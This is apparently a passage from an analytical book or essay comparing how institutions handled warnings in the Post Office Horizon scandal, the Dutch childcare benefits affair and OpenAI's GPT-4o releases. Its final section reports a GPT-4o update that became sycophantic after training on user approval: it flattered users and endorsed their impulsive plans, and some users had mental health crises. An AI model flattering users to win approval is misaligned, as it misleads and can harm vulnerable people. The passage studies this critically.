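The warnings of 2013 were much more precise. Campaigning by MPs and the subpostmaster Alan Bates had led the Post Office to hire the accountants Second Sight, who published their interim report on 8 July. They had found no evidence "so far" of system-wide problems, but had reached preliminary conclusions on only four of the 29 issues they had written up. They also reported two bugs that had affected 76 branches. One had produced false shortfalls of up to £777. The other first appeared in 2011, when the Post Office seems to have asked branches to pay back incorrect amounts. When it recurred a year later, the Post Office could not find the cause and wrote the money off. Fujitsu found the defect early in 2013.

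The day before Second Sight's interim report was published, an internal Post Office email (*Second Sight Interim Report*, 2013) shared "the good news" that the summary still included the finding of no systemic problem. It added that Second Sight had accepted most of the company's suggested changes. The next day, the Post Office (2013) said in a statement that the review "underlines our cause for confidence in the overall system", but did not mention the bugs.

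A week later the Post Office received a warning about its prosecutions. Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled them, had examined statements by Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who regularly gave expert evidence for the prosecution. Between October 2012 and April 2013 Jenkins had repeatedly written that he fully believed Horizon would accurately record all data entered into it. He didn't mention either bug, although he had told Second Sight about both. In *Advice on the use of expert evidence* (2013), Clarke concluded that Jenkins was "in plain breach of his duty as an expert witness" and that his credibility was "fatally undermined". The Post Office had therefore breached its own duty as a prosecutor, and some people already convicted in its prosecutions were entitled to know about the bugs.

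The Post Office's own lawyers gave this specific warning in writing. The company could have acted on it without switching off Horizon, which would have been very hard with more than 11,000 branches using it. It could have told every potentially affected defendant what it knew and stopped relying on Horizon evidence until someone independent had tested the system. Doing so would have led to reopened convictions, compensation and bad publicity.

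### What the board was weighing in July 2013

Post Office's *Update following the publication of the Interim Report on Horizon* (2013), a draft board paper by the company's general counsel, Susan Crichton, sets out some of these costs. The Post Office had already found a new expert and begun reviewing prosecutions from January 2010 onwards, when it started moving branches to a new version of Horizon. It believed there had been about 55 prosecutions a year, and its lawyers thought appeals might succeed in 5 to 10% of them, or between 10 and 19 convictions over three and a half years. The first volume of the Inquiry's report, which covers the whole period from 1999, puts the number of wrongful convictions at around 1,000.

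Even with the low estimate, the draft recommended against inviting subpostmasters to come forward, because they would then expect compensation and the claims "could be considerable". It proposed judging appeals and claims on their merits as they arrived, but acknowledged that this might look "bullying and unsympathetic". The legal risk therefore depended partly on how many people knew they had a case, and the Post Office held much of the information they would need.

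The chief executive, Paula Vennells, had suggested reviewing false accounting convictions going back up to ten years. The head of communications, Mark Davies, replied that this would turn the story into "front page news", and she wrote back that she would follow his advice. At the Inquiry she agreed that avoiding a review for that reason was grossly improper, and that a review might have avoided a lost decade. She also said she would never have relied on one colleague's advice alone.

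The board met on 16 July, the day after the date on Clarke's advice. According to Post Office's *Minutes of a Board meeting held on 16 July 2013* (2013), directors worried that Second Sight's review would expose the company to claims of wrongful prosecution. They asked the finance director to notify the insurers, and asked Vennells to choose who should lead the work based on "least risk for the Business". The minutes do not mention Clarke's advice. Crichton waited outside with her paper and never presented it. She told the Inquiry she had warned Vennells to expect many successful claims. Vennells said she did not recall this and that the chairman had decided not to call Crichton in. She also said she had never withheld information from the board.

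The rest of the agenda shows what else the company had to protect. It was asking the government for £218 million to restructure the branch network, and it refused to defer any of the money because that would delay breaking even by a year. Income was under pressure, and support functions had to cut their costs by 20% over three years. The board was also considering extending Fujitsu's contract by two years, and the chief information officer said there were few alternatives in the short term. The minutes record no link between these items and Horizon's reliability, so they don't prove that the funding talks kept the board quiet. But if the company had admitted that the accounts might be wrong, ministers would have heard this while they were negotiating its funding.

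Fujitsu's incentives are less clear from the documents. It maintained the system, searched it for bugs and employed the witness who vouched for it, so a finding that Horizon was unreliable would have damaged its product, its contract and its employee's evidence. But a Fujitsu engineer told the outside investigators about the bugs. Clarke thought the omission of the bugs from the court statements was arguably Fujitsu's failure too, but he did not try to establish why they were left out.

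Clarke had also advised, on 3 July, that the Post Office should record every Horizon defect and complaint in one place so that future experts and lawyers could find them. A month later he had to advise it again, this time on its duty to record and keep such material (Clarke (2013), *The Duty to Record and Retain Material*). He later told the Inquiry that the Post Office had misled and deceived him (BBC News, *Post Office 'misled and deceived me' says key lawyer*).

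### Asking the judge to step down

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The judge, Peter Fraser, divided the case into several trials, and in March 2019 he ruled for the subpostmasters on their contracts and strongly criticised the company. On 21 March, days into the next trial, which concerned Horizon itself, the Post Office asked him to withdraw, alleging bias. He refused, and also refused permission to appeal. Computer Weekly reported that the company said it would go to the Court of Appeal, but that attempt also failed.

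By then, conceding that Horizon was faulty would have meant paying the 555 claimants, giving convicted subpostmasters grounds for appeal, and contradicting what the company had told courts, MPs and the public for most of two decades. Each denial had given the company more to lose by admitting the flaw. Removing Fraser offered the chance of a new judge who had not already found against it.

Bates said the application was "made out of desperation" and complained that the Post Office had disclosed key documents very late, according to the Law Gazette. The company had advice from two eminent lawyers, Lord Neuberger and Lord Grabiner, so the board could say it was following expert opinion. *Conduct of the Bates Litigation* (2021), from an academic project on the scandal, raises concerns about the overall strategy of the Post Office, Fujitsu employees and the lawyers on their side.

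The Post Office settled in December 2019, shortly before Fraser formally handed down his Horizon judgment on the 16th. He found that bugs could cause branch shortfalls and had done so. Claimants who now want to reopen the matter call the timing "sharp practice" in their *Claimants Skeleton Argument* (2026), which presents only their side. It took a court the company could not control to establish publicly that the system was at fault, more than six years after Clarke's advice.

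### How distance protected ministers

The government owned all of the Post Office and had a director, Tom Cooper, on its board. Yet in March 2019 officials took care to keep ministers out of the decision on whether to seek the judge's recusal. Cooper (2019), in *Email from Tom Cooper to Richard Watson*, expected that the business department might ask him to join the discussion but not the decision, because challenging a judge's behaviour had wider implications for the government. Alex Chisholm, the department's top official, wanted it to keep a "distinct and detached position" so it would be "free and credible for dealing with the consequences" (Chisholm, in *Email from Alex Chisholm to Tom Cooper re Recusal application*).

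On 20 March a government lawyer, Richard Watson, asked colleagues to confirm that they should not give the minister a chance to object to the application, which he thought she had no legal power to stop. A reply in the same exchange, *Recusal* (2019), agreed that giving her that chance would make the department "a directing force in the litigation", which was "neither correct nor prudent". The minister could hear the Post Office's reasons, but the decision belonged to the board (Watson (2019), in *Email chain with Richard Watson, Gareth Evans and others*).

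The officials had respectable reasons for this. A minister who helped to remove a judge would alarm anyone who cares about independent courts, and a company's directors can't do their job if the owner decides how to handle every lawsuit. Chisholm may only have wanted the department to be trusted when it dealt with the aftermath. But an owner that funds a company and has a seat on its board can express a view even if it has no legal power to veto a decision. The officials had in effect decided in advance that the minister would know about the application without being responsible for it.

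Ministers also kept their distance selectively, staying out of prosecutions and litigation but not out of funding or public reassurance. In 1999 the prime minister negotiated over Horizon with Fujitsu's vice chairman. In July 2013 the minister for postal services made a Commons statement that the Post Office regarded as supportive, and ministers were discussing the company's funding that same month. In Robodebt an official had to edit a briefing to keep the legal objection from the minister. At the Post Office nobody needed to hide anything, because the arrangement gave ministers a standing reason not to ask. In the decision rule, *a* was therefore low for ministers before anyone did anything wrong.

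The Post Office defended its own past in a similar way. Vennells told the board in 2013 that Royal Mail had run the criminal law team until the two companies separated in April 2012, and that many of the disputed cases dated from before the separation. She told the Inquiry that she had not known until 2012 that the Post Office brought its own prosecutions, although she had joined in 2007. Fujitsu's head in Europe, Paul Patterson, likewise told the Inquiry that he had no detailed technical knowledge of Horizon and relied on his staff (Patterson, in *Fourth Corporate Witness Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*). The statement also sets out Fujitsu's understanding of what its contractual duties were for handling incidents.

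### Who has paid so far

Horizon's flaws harmed subpostmasters first. Many paid money they didn't owe, and some went to prison. Seema Misra was pregnant when a court jailed her in 2010, after Jenkins had given evidence. By May 2024, courts had overturned 103 convictions.

The people who made the decisions have so far faced hard questioning at the Inquiry and severe damage to their reputations, but no criminal trial. In mid-2026 the police were waiting for the Inquiry's final report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. Williams had by then sent warning letters to those he proposes to criticise in the volumes on the earlier years, who have a right to reply before he publishes. Some of the decisions are more than 25 years old.

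The Post Office now apologises without reservation. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, said in a statement (Post Office, 2025) that the scandal "is not one event" and that many people made choices over two decades. That fairly describes what the documents show, and it helps to explain why holding any one of those people responsible has taken so long.

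## Dutch childcare benefits: a fraud team that had to pay for itself

British ministers stayed out of the decisions about Horizon, and nobody who made those decisions has stood trial yet. The Dutch government seems to have faced more serious consequences for its treatment of parents who received childcare benefits, since the whole cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment sets the rules and budget for the childcare benefit, which began in 2005. The benefits department of the tax authority, part of the Ministry of Finance, pays the money and reclaims it from parents it thinks weren't entitled to it. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020) is the main account of what ministers and senior officials knew. It comes from a parliamentary committee that questioned them under oath.

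### How a missing signature could cost a whole year's benefit

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill. If the department found that a parent hadn't paid all of that share, or that a signature was missing, it reclaimed the entire year's benefit, which the parent had usually already spent on childcare. For example, a mother who received €10,000 in benefit but paid only €600 of her €1,000 share would have to repay the full €10,000 because she was €400 short. Parents on low incomes received the most benefit, so they generally faced the largest demands.

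The law did not require this all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the department asked the state's lawyer whether it could cancel the benefit of parents who had paid no contribution. He thought the law left room for a proportionate award and that each case needed its own assessment, but he also thought the strict reading could be defended. The department chose the strict reading and asked the courts to confirm it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted it and later allowed the department to treat paperwork errors the same way.

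The department normally offered parents in debt a payment plan based on their income, but not if it suspected intent or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, and the tax authority could seize a car or force the sale of a home. From 2012 to 2019, it applied the label "intent or gross negligence" to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. The government later examined a sample and judged 94% of the labels in it unjustified by the standards of 2020.

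An algorithm played a limited part, unlike in Robodebt, where the calculation itself was wrong. A self-learning risk model used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was Dutch, to pick out applications that looked wrong. The data protection authority found the use of this indicator discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. But staff then checked the selected applications by hand, and the all-or-nothing approach was a legal choice officials had made years earlier.

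CAF 11, the case that eventually exposed the scandal, began with human suspicion. CAF, a team the tax authority set up in 2013 to pursue people who organised fraud, investigated a childminding agency after the municipal health service raised concerns. On 10 April 2014, more than a month before the team inspected the agency's books, benefits staff decided to stop payments to about 300 parents who used it. After the inspection, fiscal investigators and prosecutors concluded that there was no fraud at the agency, but the department still pursued the parents.

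### €25 million to earn back every year

In 2010, a new government promised tougher action on fraud while cutting the tax authority's budget. Parliament then passed a law that tightened checks and raised penalties from January 2013. That spring, the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. The case did not involve childcare benefits, but Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance (a junior minister), visited the benefits staff and told them he had had enough. Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a new ministers' committee on fraud. *Ongekend onrecht* describes an "overheated" political appetite for fighting fraud, with almost any mistake soon counted as fraud.

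The extra checks needed money. In May 2013 a senior official at Social Affairs pressed the tax authority to draw up a business case for benefits. Under the plan, completed after the summer, the tax authority's benefits department would receive €25 million a year, including €16.5 million from Social Affairs' childcare budget. In return, it had to recover the €25 million each year by reducing mistaken benefit payments. The department used the money to hire about 100 full-time staff from April 2014, and its managers used the target to guide their decisions until 2019. Its director at the time, Blankestijn, testified that the ministries that had contributed wanted their money back.

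The target also took staff away from correcting mistakes. On her second working day, in December 2018, a new director, Cleyndert, had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks. The staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on extra checks to help the department meet the business case.

The all-or-nothing approach made such a target much easier to reach. To earn €25 million, the department would need 62,500 corrections if it withheld only the €400 in the invented case above, but 2,500 if it withheld the full €10,000. Robodebt's savings were promised to the central budget, whereas in the Dutch case the same department did the checking, received the funding for it and had to show a return on that funding.

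The approach was four years older than the target, though, so the target can't explain it. Blankestijn also said the yield came from ordinary work, such as rejecting applicants who didn't live in the Netherlands. Nobody has shown how much came from parents who had made small errors. Lodewijk Asscher, then the social affairs minister, recalled that during the economic crisis the ministry had bigger problems than the €25 million a year the 2013 law was supposed to raise. He also recalled that too few parents were using the benefit.

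An advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, which the government later asked for advice on compensation, was harsher, calling the business case an utterly improper incentive that had led to a form of "moral corruption". Weekers replied that there was nothing wrong with a business case as long as nobody treated it as a target. He said he had known that it existed, but not that managers were using it to guide their decisions.

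### Two ministers who doubted the rule and kept it

In October 2012 officials warned Weekers that parents at another agency, De Appelbloesem, faced demands as large as an average annual salary. On 17 December he approved a plan to ask only for the contribution they hadn't paid. Two days later the Council of State upheld full recovery from one of the parents. His officials then advised him that the law required full recovery, and he accepted this. He told the parliamentary committee that he hadn't felt free to depart from the highest court's interpretation of the law.

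His successor, Eric Wiebes, learned in late 2014 that the approach could cause parents serious financial trouble. Tax officials had proposed to Social Affairs that the tax office reclaim only the missing contribution. Wiebes supported this and was willing to raise it with Asscher if the officials couldn't agree. They couldn't, but Wiebes forgot to raise it and nobody reminded him. Social Affairs was responsible for the rule and had supplied most of the business case money, but that doesn't show that its officials refused for financial reasons.

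Officials knew that innocent parents would suffer. In February 2014 Blokpoel, the tax authority's general director, told colleagues that in a typical CAF case 80% of the clients were in the wrong and 20% were not, though he had no data for these figures. The head of the tax authority, Veld, accepted the approach, and the managers resolved to tell the politicians about the dilemma. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and Wiebes couldn't remember hearing about it.

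Court approval gave ministers a real reason to hesitate, but it was a weaker excuse than it sounds, because the department itself had sought the rulings and the government could have proposed a milder law at any time. Like the Ombudsman's report in Australia, the rulings made it safer for everyone who came later to continue as before.

The parliamentary committee blamed the judges, who for years had helped keep up a harsh practice that the law didn't require. It blamed parliament too. The Council of State's advisers had recommended a clause for hardship cases in 2004, but the cabinet refused because it thought exceptions would make the system harder to run. Parliament considered adding the clause but passed the law without it.

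### Sandra Palmen's memo

Sandra Palmen became the benefits department's coordinator for legal and technical questions in September 2016, and a manager asked her to look into CAF 11. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State departed from its earlier rulings and decided against the tax authority in the case of one of the parents. Two days later Palmen wrote that the tax authority had acted reprehensibly and advised it to compensate the parents through a settlement.

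According to *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the accounting firm PwC wrote for the finance ministry, Palmen sent the memo to a member of the department's management team on 13 March. A second member said it was important and should go to the director, but wanted one sentence changed. Palmen had written that she would have advised against the appeal the department had just lost. The revised sentence said only that the department could or should have made a different choice. The whole management team received the memo and discussed it at an away day on 14 March.

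The managers partly acted on it. They set up one group to improve procedures and another to negotiate with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. The negotiators insisted that parents first prove their entitlement. They also opposed a settlement that would take away the parents' right to appeal, because they thought such a settlement would leave parents worse off. The lawyer wanted a single sum for all the clients and pointed out that arguments over evidence had caused many of the problems. The talks stopped in June 2017.

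In August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11 and recommended compensation, but a second attempt at talks also failed. Although the concern about appeal rights was reasonable, the parents got no settlement, and the tax authority kept fighting their cases one by one.

It remains unclear whether anyone above the management team knew. In an internal email from October 2020, one of the managers wrote that the head of the tax authority and the then state secretary had followed the talks and approved. The manager did not cooperate with PwC, and nobody PwC interviewed confirmed the claim. Two MPs, Inge van Dijk and Pieter Omtzigt, examined the gaps for parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022) and could not settle the question either.

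The memo was also easy to lose, because it had no date, author, addressee or signature, and nobody passed it to the secretary who filed the management team's papers. In June 2019 the state secretary, Menno Snel, asked whether anybody had raised doubts about CAF 11. A colleague asked Palmen, who sent the memo that same day, and officials mentioned it in a draft fact sheet. Three days later they replaced the sheet with one on another subject. PwC found no clear explanation, but some of those involved said officials had concluded that the memo had never reached the top of the ministry. That was a strange reason to leave out a warning Snel had just asked for, though it makes more sense if the officials were preparing him for questions about what the leadership had known.

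Van Dijk and Omtzigt list seven occasions when the memo could have become known but did not. In 2018, internal auditors looking for CAF 11 documents searched only the names of files and folders. Government auditors received the memo two days before publishing their report in March 2020 and left it out because they found nothing new in it. It surfaced through a tip late in the parliamentary committee's investigation. The two MPs thought it extremely unlikely that so many people had simply overlooked it.

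### What parliament was told, and when

A month after the Ombudsman's report, Wiebes told parliament that nothing had shown the parents had suffered needless harm. He later called this answer "idiotic". MPs who asked for documents often received incomplete ones, because governments could withhold papers that contained officials' "personal policy views". Officials may well advise more frankly if their drafts stay private, and the parliamentary committee accepted that the exception could be legitimate. But the committee found that ministries regularly applied it too broadly, and sometimes chose what to release based on the legal or political outcome they wanted. The practice had become known as the "Rutte doctrine". The government at first withheld the most important passages of Palmen's memo too, and MPs received the full text only after the advice had become public at a hearing.

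Ministers said they had not been informed either. Weekers and Wiebes both spoke of a "layer of clay" in the tax authority that stopped bad news from reaching the top. This protected them, since they could truthfully say that nobody had told them, but it also left them defending answers that turned out to be false. In the decision rule, withholding papers lowers *p* and the layer of clay lowers *a* for the minister, without a minister having to order either.

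Questions from journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws finally prompted a proper review of the CAF 11 file, and on 4 June 2019 Snel learned that the case against the parents had been too weak. The government still waited to compensate them. *Ongekend onrecht* says the cabinet was held back by legal risks and the fear of setting an expensive precedent, not by the direct cost of compensating this group. It also says the cabinet hoped that advice from Donner's committee would cause less argument in parliament than a plan of its own.

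Snel also let forced collections continue in similar cases until early November, when parliament pressed him to pause them. The Council of State stopped supporting the all-or-nothing approach in October, and the government ended the approach on 25 December. By then 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation, more than two and a half years after Palmen recommended it.

### Resigning two months before an election

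On 15 January 2021 the cabinet responded to the committee's report and resigned. It called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government and expressed deep shame. A later cabinet repeated these words in *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2024).

Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left at once, but Rutte and most of the other ministers stayed on as caretakers. In the election already due that March, Rutte's party, the VVD, again won the most seats. Rutte led the next government as well, so the resignation did him very little harm. People were voting during a pandemic and had many other reasons for their choice, so the result doesn't show how they judged the scandal. Resigning may even have helped the party by showing contrition. Asscher, by then in opposition, lost more, giving up the leadership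 of the Labour Party the day before the cabinet fell.

The resignation was also a very late deterrent. It came nearly seven years after staff stopped the CAF 11 parents' benefits and almost four years after Palmen's memo. Weekers had left office long before the cabinet resigned. The managers who received the memo were officials, so the cabinet's fall did not remove them from their jobs.

An earlier resignation did not visibly restrain the tax authority either. Weekers stepped down in January 2014 because a new anti-fraud rule, which allowed each claimant only one bank account, had badly delayed payments. The next month, the tax authority's managers made it easier to stop a benefit by requiring only reasonable doubt about a claim instead of serious doubt. Weekers had resigned over late payments, not the treatment of suspected parents, so officials had no particular reason to see his departure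 as a warning about CAF. But it shows how little a minister's resignation can affect the people who run a system when their targets stay the same.

A collective resignation has the advantage of making deniability less useful, because ministers lose office whether or not anyone told them about the problem. But it also spreads the blame to people who had nothing to do with the decisions. In the parliamentary debate four days later (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021), one speaker told the opposition leader Geert Wilders that replacing one person, or a few, would not solve the problem.

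A second parliamentary inquiry asked why the scandal had been possible. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, 2024), extended the blame to the whole state. According to the House of Representatives' English summary, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, the government, parliament and the courts had all been blind to the unjust treatment of citizens. The inquiry also concluded that another such scandal could happen tomorrow. The MP Stultiens repeated that warning to the government in October 2024 when he asked why prevention was taking so long (*Vragen van het lid Stultiens*, 2024). Parliament debated the report with the government in January 2025.

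Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for redress. She hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but thousands of objections are still open and the budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In October 2026 MPs from several parties complained that she couldn't name concrete steps to speed up the work, and Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that she is likely to miss that deadline. She opposes extending it, partly because parents have a legal right to a timely decision and are now demanding penalty payments when the government is late.

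## GPT-4o: release dates, user numbers and testers' doubts

The Dutch tax authority took more than two years to compensate parents after Palmen advised it to. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began withdrawing a faulty update to its GPT-4o model only four days after starting to release it. But some of OpenAI's testers had been uneasy about the update before its release, and the company had hurried the launch of GPT-4o itself the year before.

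### A launch date set by a rival's conference

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, its written policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, delays or pauses. Under the framework, OpenAI rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

OpenAI set the launch of GPT-4o for 13 May 2024. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports from anonymous sources that OpenAI chose the date because Google's developer conference began the next day. The safety teams had nine days for their tests and worked more than 20 hours a day. They begged Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date couldn't move.

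According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, the testing took a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. A member of the testing team disagreed, saying that a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". His team had rehearsed, and had agreed with Murati in April that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but admitted that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

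With the fallback, OpenAI could have dropped the new version and still kept its date, so stopping would have done the company much less harm. Without it, a three-day delay would have been nearly as damaging as a month's, since either would have let Google go first. OpenAI denies that rivals influence its timing and says its release dates depend only on its own safety and readiness processes.

Investors could create the same hurry. According to Kahn and colleagues, Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed to release another model, o1, in September 2024. Their source said he was eager to show investors in a new funding round that OpenAI was still ahead, and that he overruled teams who thought o1 wasn't ready. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely.

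It is doubtful whether OpenAI shipped GPT-4o despite a warning. The staff had objected to the rushed testing, but they expected the model to pass, and their preliminary assessment was that it was safe. After the launch, a safety researcher gave colleagues a more specific warning that GPT-4o might rate "high" for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. That rating would have barred its release. OpenAI said a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher ratings. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, rates persuasion as borderline medium.

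In April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion as a risk category before release, as Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). OpenAI also said in its revised framework that it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, which meant that a rival's decision could loosen OpenAI's own limits. Some experts praised the company for being open about this policy.

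OpenAI published the GPT-4o report about 12 weeks after the launch. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, in late March 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Google published a six-page document three weeks later. It said it had tested the model before releasing it as a "preview", and denied breaking its promises. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that the testing was unfinished, but thought Google might have decided to hold back results until the full release. In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). There is no public evidence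 that Google's staff had warned of a particular flaw, but a late report makes it harder for outsiders to warn of flaws in time to affect the release.

### How flattery earned a higher score

Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update added a score based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

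Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. Using invented scores, an honest answer gets 0.8 on the older measures and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63, but if it makes up half, the flattering answer does, by 0.75 to 0.65. The totals are equal when approval makes up one third.

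OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked good on its own, had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check. Sycophancy here means flattering users and endorsing what they say, including their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The model could have become sycophantic without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

### Good numbers against a bad feeling

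Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best results for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions. A version known as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day.

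HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of this update. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt "slightly" off. Both accounts may be true if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. But the difference matters, because a report that the model feels off is barely a warning compared with the specific complaint that it flatters people.

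The company then had to decide whether to rely on its measurements or its testers. It released HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

User approval had helped to make HH flattering, and the A/B tests then measured user approval. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in such a test, so the good result was poor evidence that the testers were wrong. Robodebt's officials had likewise weighed a warning against impressive forecast savings, and the forecast turned out to be badly wrong.

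A test for sycophancy could have given the testers quantitative evidence for their doubts. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had a section against sycophancy. Yet the safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users.

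### Four days to a rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints started right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

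On 2 May OpenAI announced new release rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was testers' judgement. The company was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even minor updates and explain their known limitations. Because OpenAI set these rules itself, it would still decide how much doubt was enough to block a launch.

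The rollback did not remove the flaw entirely. The restored version, GG, dated from late March, and Altman had said that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, so OpenAI kept GG. Keeping GG is a clearer case of carrying on after a warning than releasing HH, because by then the company knew what was wrong. While it worked on a repair, it kept serving a flawed version to hundreds of millions of people. In August it switched the default to a new model, GPT-5, which outside experts found safer.

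Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and some families have sued. Some of these cases may not have involved sycophancy, and some of these people might have fallen ill anyway. But OpenAI had little chance of noticing such harm early, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

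### What a returning user is worth

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, now the head of the product, recalled that this was controversial among researchers who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when he was overseeing the HH update, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

Training on user feedback raised that measure considerably. In a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted, someone who had worked on GPT-4o called the effect on daily users a "wow" bump. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that listed goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

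OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are some evidence of that, since most people don't keep using a tool that fails them, but the count of daily users also includes people who can't stop talking to the chatbot. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may use chatbots more, but it does make daily use a risky target.

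Like the Dutch benefits department, OpenAI had a target that its managers could meet in good or bad ways. There is no evidence that OpenAI brought back the old flattery to reach its 5% target, though it did let users choose a friendlier personality. The pressure continued, and in December Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other work, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The company still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

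### Retiring a model that people had grown attached to

OpenAI found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether than to withdraw a four-day-old update. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some missed the model's warmth and felt they had lost a friend.

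OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Officials also said internally that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. Silberling noted in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026) that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

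OpenAI could have retired GPT-4o because of both low use and fear of harm, but the 0.1% was partly its own doing. By then, only people who paid at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Earlier, according to The Decoder, GPT-4o had helped ChatGPT achieve big jumps in daily users. OpenAI retired the model once the company had little to lose by doing so.

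Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can still use GPT-4o in December 2026, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last two standard versions on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. GPT-4.1 has the same dates, so the decision probably wasn't specifically about GPT-4o's flattery. The Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) describes users who were still campaigning in October to save the model. One asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves.

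### How a cheap exit affects the decision to launch

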